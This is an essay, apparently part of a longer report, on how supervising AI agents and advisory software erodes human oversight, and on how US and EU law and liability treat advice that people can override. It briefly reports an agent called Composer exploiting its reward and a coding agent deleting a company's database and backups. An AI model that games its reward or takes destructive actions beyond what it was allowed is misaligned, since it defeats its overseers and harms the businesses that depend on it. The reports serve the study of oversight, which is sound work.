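Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at judging it, lose track of what the agent has done, and grow tired of approving its steps, so they approve more readily. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mistakes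 then become even harder for the next reviewer to spot.

The evidence is better for parts of this loop than for the whole. Anthropic's testers became less careful as sessions went on, and Composer learned to exploit its reward. But nobody has shown that approvals from tired users made an agent harder to supervise, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether the loss of skill lasts.

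Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, group related actions into a single review, and have people regularly work without AI. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out.

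Many programmers would reply instead that people need not catch every mistake beforehand if tests and version control make mistakes easy to reverse. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Agents do almost all the reviewing, and human review is optional. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he adds that this would be irresponsible for a team producing code more slowly.

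A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Write *q* for the chance that a change is faulty, *d* for the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, *u* for the extra cost of dealing with it later, and *r* for the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile when

*qdu* > *r*.

If one change in 20 is faulty, a reviewer catches half the faults, and a late correction takes two extra hours, it is worth spending up to three minutes reviewing each change. If the correction takes 40 extra hours, it is worth spending up to an hour. For a tired reviewer who catches only one fault in 20, the limit falls from an hour to six minutes, but each missed fault still takes 40 extra hours to correct. Mitchell and colleagues' concern therefore matters most where mistakes take a long time to reverse.

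Tests also catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In Lopopolo's project, agents wrote the tests as well as the code, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both. His team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it automated much of that work. People made almost nine in ten of the later changes to agents' code in the projects that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examined.

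### Cheap to ignore and cheap to undo

A programmer can prevent harm by ignoring a bad suggestion, but has to recognise the fault before seeing what the code does. After an agent has acted, the fault can be easier to recognise, because a failed test or an error message may reveal it. But by then the harm may already have happened, and some of it may be impossible to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action:

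- Somebody has a complete record of how things were before.
- The person undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A private edit under version control can meet all three. If an agent publishes a customer list, a backup does not help, because people may already have copied the list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file does not retract a software release, and recommends more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

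Undoing a change can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased work that someone added after the agent's edit. A more careful method kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out.

An action that people can easily undo may also be permanent when an agent takes it. In April 2026 an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, also deleted the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to reverse such a deletion. But according to Tom's Hardware, deletions made through Railway's API, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

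Railway recovered the data, but the rental businesses still lost the 30 hours. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by either route, which will help if someone notices the deletion in that time.

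## How the law treats software whose advice a person may disregard

Railway extended its 48-hour delay only after a deletion had disrupted a customer's business. The law can require precautions before anything goes wrong, but in the United States and the European Union, a developer's obligations depend partly on how free people are to disregard the software.

### The American exemption for medical advice

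The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that advises clinicians. The statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors, such as a heart trace.
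2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Under the review condition, advice has to be easy to check as well as easy to dismiss. A dosing program that showed the dose but not the patient details and formula behind it would probably not qualify, even though clinicians could easily dismiss its advice. The condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a product doesn't lose its exemption merely because busy doctors never open the explanation.

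Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that exempt software need not comply with the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale. Many device makers must show the FDA evidence of safety and performance before selling a product. They must also investigate complaints and report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of it. They have to report some malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. The developer of an exempt product may do all this voluntarily.

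FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists warnings about drug interactions, drug allergies and duplicate prescriptions as examples of exempt software. Device law therefore does not require an American company to report a serious fault in its allergy alert. Doctors in Alabama and Saudi Arabia overrode more than 95% of the alerts that researchers examined, most of which were about interactions, allergies or duplicate prescriptions.

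By contrast, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm counts as a device, and Epic's sepsis model seems to fit that description. But reporting duties might not have revealed the model's main weakness, because someone would first have had to connect a patient's death with an alert that never appeared.

Congress let the FDA withdraw a type of software's exemption from device rules if the agency finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The agency must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. Among other things, it must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice.

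### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a medical device. A program that found only one suitable antibiotic would have had to list unsuitable ones as well or be regulated as a device.

The new guidance is more lenient. A program that gives only one recommendation still fails the condition on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this approach lets the agency change its mind later. The law firm Covington adds that the guidance does not define when only one option is appropriate. Developers will at first have to judge that themselves, although a doctor would want to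 check their judgment.

The FDA also dropped its statement that a risk score for a specific disease always fails the condition on recommendations. It now gives examples of scores that it won't regulate, such as one that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains a regulated device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't specify how short the time frame must be for the software to count as a regulated device.

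The 24-hour example reflects the agency's view of urgent decisions, which has hardly changed. In 2022 the agency treated advice for such decisions as failing the condition on recommendations, but it now relies mainly on the review condition, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. The agency adds in the guidance that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

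Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's analysis, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is thin evidence for a claim about modern hospitals, but an experiment is hardly needed to show that people can't check advice without time to do so.

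The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation, but it mentions AI only in passing, so the legal position of an adviser like Penda's AI Consult is unclear in the United States. The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by providing a plain-language account of how they built and tested the software, along with the facts about the patient that matter to the recommendation. A language model can easily produce a plausible explanation for a prescription, but that explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

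### Freedom to override as a duty in Europe

American law treats a clinician's ability to review advice as a reason to exempt the software. The EU's AI Act instead makes the ability to reject an output one of the duties that come with a high-risk system. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions;
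- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a "reject" button is of little use to an employee who expects to be punished for pressing it. For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

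These rules address most of what makes advice ignorable, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Anthropic's testers could reject any command but stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A provider might argue that a similar system met Article 14, although the requirement that oversight be "effective" gives regulators grounds to disagree. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, but the Act does not expressly require every system to record when and why people override it.

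Article 6(3) exempts some systems from these duties. The exemption applies to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, it must also meet at least one of four conditions, shown here with examples from recruitment.

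| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by language |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Polishing a manager's written assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment | Noticing that one interviewer's marks are unusually low |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating applicants' documents |

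Software can be high-risk even if its users are free to reject its advice. A recruiter who is free to ignore a ranking of applicants can still be strongly influenced by it. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. The online hiring test that labelled applicants green, yellow or red would therefore probably be high-risk, even though managers often overruled it.

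Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, as the law firm Freshfields explains, which gives them a reason to understate their software's influence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are strict. According to Gowling WLG, providers must document their reasons and can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules.

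None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### When a score counts as the decision

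European data-protection law limits how far an organisation can rely on the claim that its software only advises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked the agency for the data behind the score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

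In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's position and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation. The agency would not have to explain the decision because it had not made one, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

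This test depends on what people do with the advice, whereas the FDA's review condition depends on what the developer intends them to be able to do. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 low scores. One refuses 990 of the loans without looking further. The other examines each applicant's income and grants 300. The banks are equally free to ignore the scores, but the first is much more likely to be drawing strongly on them.

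The court did not say how much reliance is too much. A bank that examined every application properly could still refuse 990 of them, if the scores were accurate. A bank could also grant 50 loans at random to make its reliance look weaker, but this would not protect applicants. A court would need to see how staff reached their decisions, not just how often they disagreed with the score.

### Who pays when advice is wrong

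A doctor who follows bad advice usually remains responsible for the treatment. Under American malpractice law, liability depends mainly on whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this standard makes it legally safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose, the doctor takes a legal risk by following the recommendation. The law may therefore encourage doctors to ignore advice when it would help most.

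Jurors may penalize a doctor for overriding an AI, even if the software makes overriding easy. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). People judged a doctor who gave the standard treatment on an AI's advice less harshly than one who rejected that advice. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection.

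Software companies have often used contracts to shift liability to their customers. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that made hospitals and clinicians responsible for harm even when the vendor's software was at fault. The vendors reasoned that trained clinicians, who decide whether to act on the software's output, should have caught the error. This reasoning uses the clinician's role as a safeguard as a legal defence, whether or not the clinician had a realistic chance of noticing the error.

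Companies whose software makes the diagnosis can't easily use that defence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist checking the image. In the trial behind the authorisation, it detected 87% of patients with the condition and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors. American Medical Association policy is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do both. The clinic is still responsible for tasks such as making the referral.

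European law will soon make this contrast less sharp. A revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A patient injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If a doctor failed to catch the error, the maker still owes the patient the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the doctor.

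The directive may not cover all advice. Under the older rules, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper column that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes was not a defective product. The new directive also excludes pure information, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot that gave the same advice was defective software or had only provided wrong information.

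### Whether this weakens the incentive to improve

Suppose a developer could make a repair that would prevent *n* wrong outputs a year. People would have followed a share *f* of them, each causing average harm *L*, and the developer pays a share *s* of that harm. The repair saves the developer

*n* × *f* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose a repair prevents 1,000 wrong outputs a year and *L* is $10,000. The developer of an autonomous system who accepts full liability saves $10 million a year. If the same software only advises, and clinicians catch half of its errors, the repair prevents $5 million of harm a year, and a developer who pays for a tenth of that harm saves $500,000. If the repair costs $2 million a year, only the developer of the autonomous system will make it, even though patients using the advisory version would also gain more than it costs.

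Ignorability has two separate effects in this example. The fall from $10 million to $5 million reflects real protection, since clinicians stop half of the errors, which makes the repair worth less. The fall from $5 million to $500,000 occurs because the contract and the courts leave other people to pay. Only the second fall supports the hidden-cost claim, and a change in the law could reverse it without making the advice harder to reject.

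The risk of losing customers can also make a repair worthwhile. If the fault would also lose the developer a $1.6 million contract, the repair pays for itself. But hospitals must learn about the fault and be able to switch to another developer. Koppel and Kreda reported that some vendors' contracts stopped customers from disclosing problems. The Cures Act, which also exempted advisory software, later barred developers of certified record systems from imposing most such restrictions. Hospitals still find it very hard to switch record systems, so an established developer with a bad reputation may lose few customers.

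The exemption, the contracts and Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability are well documented. The claim that the exemption and the contracts slow repairs to advisory software is an inference. Nobody appears to have compared how quickly developers repair similar faults in exempt and regulated medical software. Digital Diagnostics is a poor test because its product also had to pass FDA review, so the product's performance can't be credited to liability alone. Car recalls show that a legal duty can get known faults repaired, but not that it makes companies look for faults.

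Evidence from medicine suggests that the threat of lawsuits may improve safety less than the calculation implies. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was mostly not associated with better care. Those studies concerned doctors and hospitals, but a software company may respond more strongly to liability because one repair can prevent the same error in hundreds of hospitals.

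Liability can also make advice worse. *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified To Reduce 'Alert Fatigue'* (Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues, 2011) argues that vendors keep excessive drug warnings partly because they fear being sued over one they removed. A patient can point to a missing warning much more easily than to the many irrelevant ones that led the doctor to stop reading them.

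### Oversight that protects the system

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who is formally in charge of an automated system but has little control over it can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. She named this danger after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

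One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Elish's cases involve control systems, but her argument applies readily to advice, because a person who accepts advice is even more clearly the one who decided. The UCSF nurse who gave 38½ pills could easily have become a moral crumple zone if the hospital had not also investigated the ordering screen, the pharmacy and the alerts.

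Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argues more broadly that people generally cannot do the oversight expected of them. Green says the policies also cause harm by making it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms and by shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

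Experiments and field studies support much of Green's first point, including the study in which 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But "cannot" is too strong as a general rule. Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used a score well without following it closely. Green's demand for evidence about the particular task is easier to defend, because it would permit oversight like Allegheny County's and rule out oversight that fails.

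### The case for lighter rules on advice

The best argument for lighter rules depends only on people catching some errors and on regulation having drawbacks of its own. Hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic run many alerts and often need to adjust them quickly. If each change needed the FDA's permission, faulty alerts would stay in use longer. Much medical software also only applies published guidelines, which doctors were already free to read and ignore long before computers displayed them.

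Heavy rules can also keep useful advice from patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated regulation could delay access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to comply, but the concern is reasonable. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise such companies, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also worry that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients.

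These arguments are much stronger against requiring approval before sale than against requiring reports afterwards. A hospital can change an alert the same day and still report that the old version contributed to an injury. American law removes both requirements when software meets the four conditions.

A discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026 separately considers how strongly software directs or takes an action and the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Advice can therefore be rated riskier than action. In the examples summarised by Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor"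 doesn't make such advice less directive, and advice to patients may rank higher because they can't check it.

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat their original tests at intervals, or have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. Such a review could find wrong advice that doctors accepted, which a record of overrides would miss. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours the exchange partly because studies before launch can bankrupt a small developer. The exchange would not affect software that remains exempt, and the paper does not settle which generative AI tools count as devices. The FDA describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.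 Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.
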